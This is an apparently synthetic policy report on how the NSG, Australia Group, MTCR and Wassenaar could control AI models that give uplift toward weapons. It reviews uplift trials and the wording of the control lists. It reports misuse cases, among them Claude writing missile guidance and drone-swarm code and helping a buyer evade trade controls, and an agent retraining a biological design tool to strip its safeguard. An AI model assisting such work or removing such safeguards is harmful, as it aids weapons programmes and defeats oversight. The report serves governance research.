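# Export-control regimes as a venue for limiting AI help with weapons development

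## The four export-control regimes and what they regulate

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical information out of the country. Governments place these controls on weapons and on dual-use items, which have both civilian and weapons uses. For example, a fermenter that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax bacteria. Many of the states that supply these items coordinate their controls through four informal groups, known as the multilateral export-control regimes: the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), the Australia Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and the Wassenaar Arrangement.

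An AI model that can help a scientist design a protein or fix a failing experiment might also help somebody build a weapon, and its developer can send it abroad in the time a download takes. Governments might be able to limit the spread of that help through the regimes that already restrict weapons technology. Members of at least one regime, the Australia Group, have started to discuss AI. At their annual meeting in Paris in June 2026, they "noted both its benefits and risks", according to the chair's statement (Australia Group, 2026), which announced no control on AI models.

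### From a regime's list to a binding rule

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) distinguishes export controls, which traditionally apply to every recipient, from trade sanctions, which target one state or buyer to change its behaviour. The regimes therefore list items rather than countries. If a regime listed a type of AI model, a company in a participating state would normally need a licence to send it to either Norway or North Korea, though the application for Norway would be much more likely to be approved.

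An exporter checks its product against the national control list and, if it finds a match, applies to the national licensing authority. Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), officials should then consider the buyer's record, including any earlier refusal or diversion, whether the stated use makes sense, the middlemen involved, and how well the recipient country runs its own export controls. They should refuse if they judge that the buyer intends the item for a chemical or biological weapons programme or for terrorism, or if they see a significant risk of diversion. A government may use a faster procedure for destinations with an excellent record.

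Only the individual government can grant or refuse an export licence, and the regimes do not make law. *The multilateral export control regimes*, by Brockmann and Héau, describes the guidelines and lists as only politically binding, which leaves each participant to put them into effect through its own legislation.

In June 2023, for example, the Australia Group agreed to add dipropylamine to its list of precursors, the ingredients from which someone could make a chemical weapon. The agreement did not bind American exporters. Their legal duty came from a US regulation that took effect on 23 December 2024, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Chemicals and Biological Agents Updated*. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US licensing agency for dual-use items, had combined the decisions of four Australia Group meetings into a single rule. The duty took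 effect about eighteen months after the agreement, even though the chemical was uncontroversial and the United States supported the change.

The NSG publishes agreed list changes on its website every year and sends them to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) every three years for official publication. Each government decides whether to act on the website version or wait for the official one, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) explained in a presentation to treaty members. The IAEA published the decisions of 2023, 2024 and 2025 together in April 2026. A government that waits for the official text could therefore apply a change from July 2023 almost three years later and still follow the group's rules.

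No central body enforces the regimes' rules. The MTCR has no regime-wide provisions on compliance or verification, and partners raise any doubts about one another bilaterally. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement* finds no formal mechanism for enforcing compliance in that regime. A government that neglected an agreed entry on AI would face little more than complaints from its partners.

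### Where the regimes came from

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the oldest of the four regimes, arose from India's first nuclear test in 1974, which showed that a country could misuse nuclear technology supplied for peaceful purposes. In 1975 Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany began meeting in London. *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the group's own history, describes what followed. In 1978 the suppliers published guidelines with a "Trigger List" of items specially made for nuclear use. Exporting a listed item triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards in the receiving country. The group then did almost nothing until the early 1990s, by which time it had become clear that a member of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had bought unlisted dual-use items and used them to build items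 that were on the list. In 1992 the participants adopted a second list, for dual-use items. This matters for AI because the suppliers accepted that they had to control things one step removed from the sensitive equipment, and an AI model is also at least one step removed.

Fifteen states and the European Commission formed the Australia Group in 1985, on Australia's initiative, after a United Nations investigation of chemical weapons use in the Iran–Iraq war found that the ingredients and equipment had come from several Western states. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) describes how the group's controls then expanded. Participants tightened them after Western companies helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. They extended the controls to biological weapons in 1991 and later to manufacturing equipment and its related software and technology. The group now keeps five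 common lists, covering precursors, chemical equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. Its *Activities* page gives a total of 89 precursor chemicals for which all participants require licences.

The G7 countries created the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear warheads. In 1992 its members extended its purpose to cover the delivery of chemical and biological weapons. Its strictest controls apply to rockets and drones able to carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Its list also covers major subsystems, components, materials, software and technical information.

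The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded COCOM, the committee that coordinated Western restrictions on sales to the communist states during the Cold War. COCOM had 17 members when it closed in March 1994. Wassenaar began work in 1996 with 33 founding states, including Russia, and dropped the idea of a common enemy. Its stated aim is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of conventional arms and of the dual-use goods and technologies that support them. Its munitions list has 22 categories, according to *General Debate Statement* (Molnár, 2026), an address by the head of its secretariat. A separate list covers dual-use items.

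| Regime | Founded | Subject | Participants | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear items and nuclear-related dual-use items | 48 governments | Yes | Yes |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Items for chemical and biological weapons | 42 states and the EU | No | No |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, and related items | 35 states | Yes | No |
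| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use items | 42 states | Yes | No |

The NSG and Australia Group figures come from their 2026 documents, and the MTCR figure comes from its current list of partners. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) names all 42 of its states, and Molnár gave the same number in August 2026. Every regime decides by consensus, so Russian or Chinese membership, shown in the last two columns, greatly affects what each could do. Russia has vetoed new list entries. China joined the NSG in 2004, but its applications to the other three stalled.

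All four regimes publish their control lists. The European Union bases its own export-control law on them, and many non-members copy them. A state can also declare itself an adherent, which means it promises to follow a regime's rules without joining or having a vote. Albania and Montenegro did so with the Australia Group in 2025, the first to do so since Kazakhstan ten years earlier. Israel, India and Pakistan are among the adherents to the NSG's guidelines. A well-written entry on AI could therefore spread to countries that had no part in drafting it, although none of them would have to adopt it.

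### How participants work together

Each regime has control lists of items that need an export application and guidelines for how governments should treat those applications. The guidelines differ in strictness. MTCR partners have a strong presumption against exporting complete long-range missiles, and they never export the factories that make them. The NSG's guidelines require a state without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities before it can receive anything on the Trigger List. Officials in all the regimes have much more discretion over most dual-use items.

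Because each government licenses exports separately, a buyer refused by one supplier can try another. Participants therefore send one another denial notifications, which are confidential notices that they have refused a licence. In the Australia Group, the NSG and the MTCR, they also promise not to undercut each other's refusals. If Germany refuses to license the sale of a listed piece of laboratory equipment to a company, and the company then applies to a supplier in Japan, the Japanese government should consult Germany before approving the sale. Japan may still approve it afterwards, since the promise requires only consultation.

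The Australia Group's version of this promise would fit AI badly. It applies to exports "essentially identical" to the one refused, which the group defines as the same chemical or biological agent or, for equipment, a similar specification going to the same recipient. The definition does not mention software. The promise also excludes refusals that a government makes under a catch-all control, which requires a licence for an unlisted item because of its suspected use or user. Unless the group amended its rules, one participant's refusal to export an AI model would not clearly oblige the others to do anything.

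Catch-all controls, which can apply to unlisted items, are also part of the common system. The MTCR has required them of all partners since 2003, and the NSG adopted them in 2004. Under the Australia Group's rules, exporters must seek a licence when the authorities tell them that an unlisted item may be meant for chemical or biological weapons. An exporter who knows of such a purpose must report it, and the authorities then decide whether to require a licence. In principle, these controls could cover an AI model that no regime has listed. But they depend on somebody knowing or suspecting what a particular recipient intends, and a company with millions of users will seldom know that about any one of them.

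### What every state must do under Resolution 1540

Joining a regime is voluntary, but United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, binds all states. Brockmann calls it the first international legal requirement for states to have adequate export controls. It obliges them to "take and enforce effective measures to establish domestic controls" (as quoted by the Nuclear Suppliers Group) against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery, including appropriate controls over related materials. The resolution put particular emphasis on keeping weapons from terrorists and other non-state users, whereas the regimes developed mainly in response to states' weapons programmes.

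The resolution has more legal force than a regime commitment but is less detailed. It requires governments to have controls but does not include a technical list of what to control. The regimes can supply that detail, and both the NSG and the MTCR present their guidelines as a way to meet the obligation. The resolution also leaves out conventional arms, the main subject of the Wassenaar Arrangement. For AI, it gives governments a legal reason to act if a model would help terrorists obtain a biological weapon, but it does not specify which models need a licence or what a developer must do to get one.

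### AI models and the limit of border controls

An export-control regime that covered AI models would have to deal with their weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts until a model produces useful output. The weights are stored in computer files, and anyone who has the files can run the model and alter it, for instance by retraining it to answer questions that its developer had taught it to refuse. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, so they can cut off a suspicious customer. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and they cannot recall files that thousands of people have already copied.

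A biological design tool is a specialised AI model trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or similar objects. Its output may be a genetic sequence, which is of little use to someone who cannot work with it in a laboratory.

The worry about both kinds of model is uplift, which is how much an AI system increases a person's or state's ability to develop a weapon, compared with other available means. A model that recites a recipe a chemist could find in a library provides almost no uplift, but one that works out why the chemist's reaction keeps failing may provide a lot. The same answer can also help a novice greatly and a state laboratory with its own specialists hardly at all, so a control list cannot record a single level of uplift for each model.

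The regimes govern transfers across borders, so even a perfect control list would leave much of the problem unaddressed. The Australia Group's guidelines cover transfers "to any destination beyond the Government's national jurisdiction or control". These include intangible transfers, so sending controlled software abroad by download counts just as mailing a disk does. But a company that trains a biological design tool in its own country has transferred nothing abroad, and neither has a resident who uses the tool there, whatever the purpose. A regime's control list does not require a government to restrict training or domestic use. A government can do so through its own laws, and Resolution 1540, which refers to domestic controls, may give it grounds to.

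Export controls can still affect training indirectly by restricting hardware. SIPRI notes that the United States has restricted transfers of advanced semiconductors to China since 2018, and developers need large numbers of such chips to train the most capable models. Such controls make training harder in a country that cannot buy the chips, but they don't affect models trained in the country that makes them or in any country that can buy them freely.

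## Which weapons AI could help build, and which regime covers each

Each regime can restrict only items that relate to its own kind of weapon, so the right venue for an AI control depends on what AI helps people build. The public evidence about this help is best for biology, where researchers have run several controlled trials. There is little for missiles and almost none for nuclear weapons.

| Weapon | Regime with the closest remit | Public evidence of uplift |
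|---|---|---|
| Biological | Australia Group | Large gains on computer tasks; no significant gain in the one large laboratory trial, which used 2025 models |
| Chemical | Australia Group | Expert-level answers, but no material gain in the quality of attack plans |
| Nuclear | Nuclear Suppliers Group | No material gain in one trial about smuggling; no published trial on weapon design |
| Missiles and long-range drones | Missile Technology Control Regime | One documented case of misuse, no trials |
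| Cyber and conventional arms, including small drones | Wassenaar Arrangement | Mostly insignificant gains in a hacking trial; several cases of misuse, some linked to states |

The most direct way to measure uplift is a controlled trial, in which researchers give some participants an AI model, give the others only the internet, and compare the results. Tests that compare a model with human experts are cheaper and more common. They show what the model can do on its own, but a person might still fail to make use of it. Developers also publish reports of real misuse and system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. The misuse reports show what people have tried to do with AI, but not how far they would have got without it.

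### Biological weapons

Most of this research concerns large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, by early 2025 one LLM, OpenAI's o3, outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

Novices can use some of this knowledge, at least at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. But only ten people without a science background answered the written questions, and only 47 with technical backgrounds did the coding tasks. The experts also had no AI and only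 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) contains a similar result for planning. Non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus than a group with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible plan, for example, this would mean about 54% of the AI group did, which is 2.7 times the success rate, not 4.7. The institute also tested some AI-written plans in a laboratory and found them feasible.

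Carrying out a plan is harder than writing one. Earlier laboratory trials had ten participants or fewer, including a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, for an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet and LLMs with the safety filters turned off (77 people) or only the internet (76 people). Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group.

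The trial found no significant benefit, but so few participants finished that it could easily have missed a moderate one. The AI group's true success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about a quarter of the internet group's to 2.6 times as high. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, although the range still included no effect. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group than the internet group reached the step.

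Rodriguez, Mak and Admans partly blame bad advice from the models for the novices' failures in the trial, which some people read as proof that a novice lacks "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that comes only from experience. Their paper, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, is a November 2026 reanalysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND. For one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials. Their notebooks showed that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on step may therefore have been as high as 41%. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a new trial might well find more uplift. The reanalysis can't be used to estimate how much more, because it examined only the group with AI.

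Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. But in the 2025 trial, most novices failed to finish even with a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks to learn. Inexperience probably still stops many people, though governments would be unwise to rely on it as models improve.

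The developers' assessments are more recent than the laboratory trial. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon, but it was somewhat unsure. This is a company's judgement about its own product, and nobody has published a laboratory trial of a comparable model.

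For an export control, other available models may be a better comparison than the internet. If a government refuses a licence for one model and the buyer can download another just as good, the refusal achieves little. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, compares its Beam model with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, as aids to a novice planning to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a small trial that involved no laboratory work and gave no statistically significant result.

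All of this falls within the Australia Group's remit. The Strategist's *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* (2025) noted that the group's discussions had touched on AI by August 2025 and urged members to prioritize the subject.

### Chemical weapons

The Australia Group also covers chemical weapons, but researchers have studied AI help with these much less. UK AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended chemistry questions, on which people with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 48%, and it reports that leading models now score higher. The questions test knowledge and don't measure whether a novice could use it.

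In the largest trial to include chemical weapons, researchers at Amazon and their partners asked 527 non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks from the point of view of a fictional attacker (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). Some used an unreleased AI model from the start, some used only a search engine, and some planned without AI on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Experts scored the plans without knowing which involved AI. The researchers counted uplift as material only if the gain was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans.

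The chemical plans did not meet this standard. AI somewhat improved the operational side of revised plans but not the chemistry. The experts judged the model's instruction to be at least expert level in 69% of the chemical plans made with AI, but this evidently did not lead to much better plans, perhaps because the participants could find enough on the internet or could not apply what the model told them. The strict standard makes a false positive unlikely but could hide a smaller effect. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would work.

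### Nuclear and radiological weapons

Gupta and colleagues found material uplift for only one type of weapon, radiological devices, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. After the developers retrained the model and updated its filters, a repeat test no longer showed material uplift. None of the four regimes focuses mainly on radiological weapons. The NSG comes closest because it deals with nuclear materials, but its lists concentrate on what a country needs to build a nuclear explosive.

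In the nuclear portion of the trial, about 135 people were asked to plan how to smuggle nuclear material across a border, and the trial found no meaningful uplift. This result doesn't show whether AI could help a country enrich uranium or design a warhead, the kinds of work that the NSG's controls are meant to obstruct.

There seems to be no public trial of AI help with either. Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on tests for nuclear risk, and a few governments may have learned a good deal from such work. Much of the underlying knowledge is secret, so a government that wanted the NSG to control AI models might have to persuade 47 others, including Russia and China, without showing them its evidence.

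### Missiles and drones

No published trial compares people designing missiles with and without AI. The best evidence is a case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a further set of missiles. It used several copies of Claude in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but missed others.

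The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. The MTCR would clearly cover a missile of that range. But the group already had hardware and expertise, and it is unclear from the case how much longer the work would have taken without AI.

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) also tested in simulation whether models could write flight software for small drones without human help. The best performer, Claude Opus 5, hit a parked, highly visible car on 80% of launches. Across all nine settings, some with camouflaged or evading vehicles, it hit on 20% of 540 launches. Kimi K3's hit rates were 15% and 1.6%, respectively. The company acknowledges that it did not measure uplift directly.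 The test had no comparison group of engineers working without AI, and simulation leaves out much of what goes wrong in real flight.

These small drones are covered by a different regime from the Yemeni missile. A small quadcopter has far less range and payload than the level at which the MTCR's strictest controls begin. If armed, it is a conventional weapon, so the Wassenaar Arrangement covers it. The same guidance skills could therefore fall under either regime, depending on the size of the aircraft.

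### Cyber and conventional arms

Wassenaar has the broadest subject of the four regimes, and its participants also control some software for breaking into computers.

Anthropic describes several cases related to conventional weapons. A small team in Russia used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones, ran it in simulation, and loaded parts of it onto real circuit boards. A user in China, whom Anthropic linked to military research institutions, built a set of about 16 software modules for jamming radars and suppressing air defences, then changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Another user, apparently a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, tried to get around European trade controls by having Claude find intermediaries and draft emails that hid the final buyer. This last case should concern every regime, because it shows that AI can help buyers evade existing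 controls.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of AI help with hacking, which RAND ran for the AI Security Institute. The trial gave 157 people three complete attack sequences to attempt, and half of the participants had AI. The gains from AI were generally not statistically significant. On the easiest sequence, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with technical skills. Hardly anyone completed the harder sequences with or without AI, so the trial could not have detected much uplift there. The models also refused some requests from half of the participants who used them.

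A skilled team can get more out of the same technology. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group that it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had Anthropic's coding agent, an AI system that carries out a series of steps on its own, attack roughly thirty organisations, and it broke into a small number of them. The RAND trial measured whether AI could teach people to hack, whereas these attackers already knew how and used AI to do the work.

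### General-purpose models and specialised tools

Nearly all of these studies and cases concern general-purpose models. People used one family of these models, Claude, for missile guidance, air-defence targeting and hacking, and Anthropic reports that others used it for research on viruses and toxins. The MTCR could list such a model because it can help a missile designer, but the Australia Group and Wassenaar would have equally good reasons to list it.

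It is easier to tell which regime would cover a specialised tool. The Australia Group is the obvious place to discuss a biological design tool that could help make a pathogen more dangerous. The same goes for AI that chemists use to find new drugs, because it could also be used to design toxic molecules. *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, recounts that a drug-discovery model run in reverse can generate 40,000 such molecules in six hours. Someone would still have to make them, and the figure does not measure uplift.

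The Australia Group already controls fermenters despite their widespread civilian use, so civilian use is not the main obstacle to controlling general-purpose AI models. The bigger obstacle is that one model may be relevant to the weapons covered by all four regimes, while a fermenter is relevant to those covered by only one.

The usual wording of software controls also makes chatbots hard to cover. *Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen Export Controls on Biological Items* (Brockmann and Héau, 2025) explains that these controls normally depend either on specific technical capabilities or on whether the software was "specially designed or modified" to develop, produce or use another controlled item. A specialised tool might meet either test. Developers do not design chatbots to produce listed items, so a regime would have to define which capabilities to control, and each regime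 would define them according to the weapons it covers.

No regime therefore has clear authority over general-purpose models. Each of the four could add its own control-list entry, but they have different members and would be acting on very different evidence. China belongs only to the NSG, where the public case for a control is weakest. Wassenaar is broad, but it would be an odd place to control a model whose greatest danger was biological.

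Controlling only the specialised tools would not be enough either. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes how a non-expert in biology used Claude Code to retrain Evo 2, a biological design tool trained on genomes, effectively removing a safety measure its developers had built in. This is one small case study, but it shows the weakness of an Australia Group control that listed the design tool but not the agent. GovAI adds that future agents could greatly speed up the creation of new specialised tools for harmful purposes.

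### Uplift to individuals and uplift to states

Governments built the regimes mainly to slow other states' weapons programmes, whereas most of the trials measure help to novices. A novice acting alone usually lacks skill, materials and a laboratory, and AI can make up for only part of that. A state programme has all three and may want AI mainly to save its specialists time.

It is unclear whether AI helps novices or trained people more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with university-level training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. The RAND hacking trial provided weak evidence of the opposite. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in chemical and biological weapons, a category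 that would include states.

Evidence of how state-linked scientists use AI comes largely from the same company, Anthropic. It describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development, most of them linked to state or military institutions. One user had Claude draft a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour. Another had access only to weaker models, which Anthropic thinks provided mainly clerical help. A third worked on compounds derived from toxins on the Australia Group's control list, with the stated aim of finding new medicines. When the company reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

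The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed these findings before publication, saw "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm, and the published details support its more cautious reading. They show that scientists in state-supported programmes want American models for dual-use research and will get around restrictions to access them, but not that any of these projects was part of a weapons programme.

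Export licensing works much better against states than against lone attackers. Officials can identify and investigate a military institute that wants a model, at least when it applies under its own name, but a lone attacker may download a model anonymously or live in the developer's own country. Export controls are therefore least able to prevent uplift to novices, which is the best-measured kind.

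## How the present control lists treat AI models

No regime has listed AI models as a category. A model needs an export licence only if it fits an entry that governments wrote for other software or technical information, or if someone knows or suspects that the recipient wants it for a weapon. A model built to simulate a large missile would fit an existing entry, but the general-purpose chatbots that most of the evidence on uplift concerns usually would not.

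### Software, technology and model weights

The control lists divide intangible items into software and technology. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) defines software as a collection of programs, and a program as "a sequence of instructions" that a computer can execute. Technology is the "specific information" someone needs to develop, produce or use a product. It can be technical data, such as blueprints and manuals, or technical assistance, such as training and consulting.

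Model weights don't fit neatly into either the software or the technology category. They are numbers, not instructions, and do nothing until a separate program runs them, so an exporter could argue that they are not software. The MTCR's examples of technical data include "models", "formulae", "algorithms" and "tables". The drafters were probably thinking of engineering models, but nothing in the definition excludes a trained neural network. In a 2026 analysis for SIPRI, Kolja Brockmann accepts that a government may treat an AI model, its training data or its algorithms as software or as technology. The choice matters because the two categories have different tests and slightly different exemptions.

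### When software needs a licence

Some entries describe software by its function. According to *Export Controls and Intangible Goods*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, Wassenaar has such entries for air traffic control software and certain chip-design programs. Wassenaar also lists intrusion software, which is used to break into computers. CSIS explains that Wassenaar at first mainly covered software directly related to controlled hardware, and it sees the decision to list chip-design programs, published in January 2022, as a move towards controlling software in its own right.

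Most software entries instead cover programs "specially designed", or "specially designed or modified", for a listed item. The MTCR defines these terms differently. Equipment is specially designed for a missile only "if it has no other function or use". Software is modified if someone has intentionally changed it to fit a particular purpose, even if it still fits others. A chatbot that also drafts letters could not be specially designed for a missile in this sense. But if a company retrained the chatbot on guidance problems so it could help develop missiles, the new version might count as modified.

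The MTCR also uses the phrase "capable of", which covers anything suitable for a purpose, regardless of why someone made it. Any memory circuit built to military specifications, for example, would be "capable of" operating in a guidance system. A general-purpose model could therefore need a licence under one of these phrases but not another.

### Software entries for nuclear weapons and missiles

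Most software entries in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) concern particular machines. Entry 1.D.2 covers software specially designed or modified to develop, produce or use listed machine tools. A note excludes software that only generates the commands for machining a part. An AI model built to write those commands would probably not need a licence under this entry, even if the part were for a weapon.

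Entry 3.D.1 covers software specially designed for using certain equipment related to uranium enrichment, including machines that balance fast-spinning rotors. Entry 3.D.2 covers software specially designed to raise the performance of an ordinary frequency changer, which controls the speed of a motor, to the level at which the hardware itself would need a licence. Entry 1.D.3, by contrast, depends mainly on what the software can do, and covers software that enables electronic devices to control five or more axes of a machine tool at once.

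The section on components for nuclear explosives, such as detonators, has no software entries, but entry 6.E.1 covers technology for developing, producing or using those components. Under this list, an AI model for designing detonators would therefore need a licence only if a government treated it as technology. When the Nuclear Suppliers Group summarised its 2025 list changes for treaty members, it mentioned only turboexpanders, machines used in making heavy water.

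The missile list comes closer to covering AI. Entry 16.D.1 of the MTCR annex covers software "specially designed for modelling, simulation, or design integration" of the large rockets and drones under the regime's strictest controls, or of their major subsystems. A technical note specifically mentions aerodynamic and thermodynamic analysis. *Modeling and Design Software*, a chapter on this entry in an older MTCR handbook, explains that most such programs represent the physics of a missile in operation, and that users can tailor some to a particular missile's exact shape. An AI model trained to predict the airflow around a missile would do the same job by a different method. The chapter names 18 countries whose companies produce this software, including China, which is not an MTCR member.

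Several other missile entries could apply to narrower AI tools:

- 1.D.2 covers software specially designed or modified to coordinate more than one subsystem of a large missile.
- 12.D.2 covers software specially designed or modified to work out a missile's position throughout its flight from recorded data.
- 17.D.1 covers software specially designed for stealth, and the related technology entry includes databases specially designed for analysing how to make a missile harder to detect. Some training data could therefore already need a licence.

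Wassenaar's munitions list covers software in entry ML21. An older version of the corresponding EU entry, in the *List of Defence-Related Products*, covers software specially designed to model, simulate or evaluate military weapon systems. It also covers software "for determining the effects of conventional, nuclear, chemical or biological warfare weapons". This second phrase doesn't require the software to be "specially designed", so it could cover an AI model that predicts how far a biological agent would spread from a bomb. It would not obviously cover a model that helps someone make the agent.

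### When technology needs a licence

Brockmann explains that Wassenaar's test for technology is whether the information is "required" for "achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions" of a listed item. Being useful is not enough. For example, if a list covers machine tools above a certain accuracy, a textbook on machine tools would help a manufacturer but would not by itself get a machine over that threshold. A correction method that raised an unlisted machine's accuracy above the threshold probably would meet the test.

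Brockmann argues that basic machine-learning algorithms rarely pass this test because people use them for so many purposes. This holds even if the finished model would need a licence. A chatbot's weights raise a similar problem because, although they contain knowledge relevant to thousands of listed items, an engineer could usually reach the controlled performance without them.

The other three regimes also refer to technology "directly associated" with listed items. The Nuclear Suppliers Group wants governments to examine such technology as strictly as the item itself, as far as their national laws allow. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) applies the phrase to pathogens and toxins as well as equipment. A listed virus has no controlled performance level, so Wassenaar's test would be hard to use, and officials must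 instead judge how closely the information relates to that virus.

### What the exemptions leave out

All these regimes exempt software and technology "in the public domain". The MTCR, the Australia Group and the NSG define this as material made available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", not counting copyright restrictions. An open-weight model generally fits the definition. A licence that banned harmful uses but allowed anyone to pass on the files would probably not change this, because the definition concerns dissemination, not use. A developer that gave the weights only to approved laboratories and forbade them to share the files could not claim the exemption.

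The definition does not require a government to have approved the release, so a developer might remove a model from control by publishing it. A government could argue that the first upload was an export of something not yet public, but the regimes' definitions don't settle that dispute.

A note in the missile list limits the software exemptions to "general purpose, mass market" software. Read literally, the note would require a licence for a specialised missile simulator even after its developer had published it, if officials classed the simulator as software. If they classed the same file as technology, the ordinary public-domain exemption would apply. The NSG and Australia Group lists contain no such limit.

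The exemption for mass-market software covers products that retailers sell from stock without restriction, including online, and that users can install without much help from the supplier. It doesn't fit the weights of a closed chatbot, because the company sells access to the model and customers never install it.

Basic scientific research is also exempt, but only from the controls on technology. The regimes define it as work done mainly to acquire new knowledge and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". A university study of how proteins fold might qualify, but a company's work on designing a vaccine probably would not, because it has a practical aim. These general rules change slowly. The latest revision of the EU's list did not change its general notes, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025).

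### Catch-all controls on unlisted models

An unlisted model may still need a licence because of what the recipient plans to do with it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's catch-all paragraph expects members to require a licence for any unlisted item that is or may be intended for a "nuclear explosive activity", which includes research and design as well as manufacture. The paragraph does not mention uranium enrichment outside IAEA safeguards, which the group's guidelines define as a separate activity. To use the catch-all against an AI model meant for a secret enrichment plant, a government would probably have to link the plant to nuclear explosives.

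Brockmann notes that catch-all controls can also cover military uses in a country under a UN arms embargo. This matters for general-purpose models because the military use need not involve weapons of mass destruction.

EU law lets each member state decide whether an exporter needs a licence when it has grounds to suspect a prohibited use. Ireland, Italy, Austria and Sweden require one in that case, while Germany, France, Spain and the Netherlands do not, according to the Official Journal of the European Union (2026). If a developer in Dublin suspected that a customer wanted its model for a biological weapon, it would have to apply for a licence. A developer in Paris would not have to apply on suspicion alone, but it would have duties if it knew of the purpose or if the authorities warned it.

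### Four models under the existing rules

The following examples apply these rules to four models that a company might want to send abroad. In each one, nobody has evidence of a weapons purpose at the start, so no catch-all control applies at that point.

| Model | Software test | Technology test | Exemption | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed weights of a general chatbot | Not specially designed for a listed item | Probably not "required" for one | None | No licence |
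| The same weights, published openly | Same | Same | Public domain | No licence |
| Unpublished biological model trained on restricted data | No matching entry | Possibly "directly associated" with a listed pathogen | Perhaps basic research | Depends on the government |
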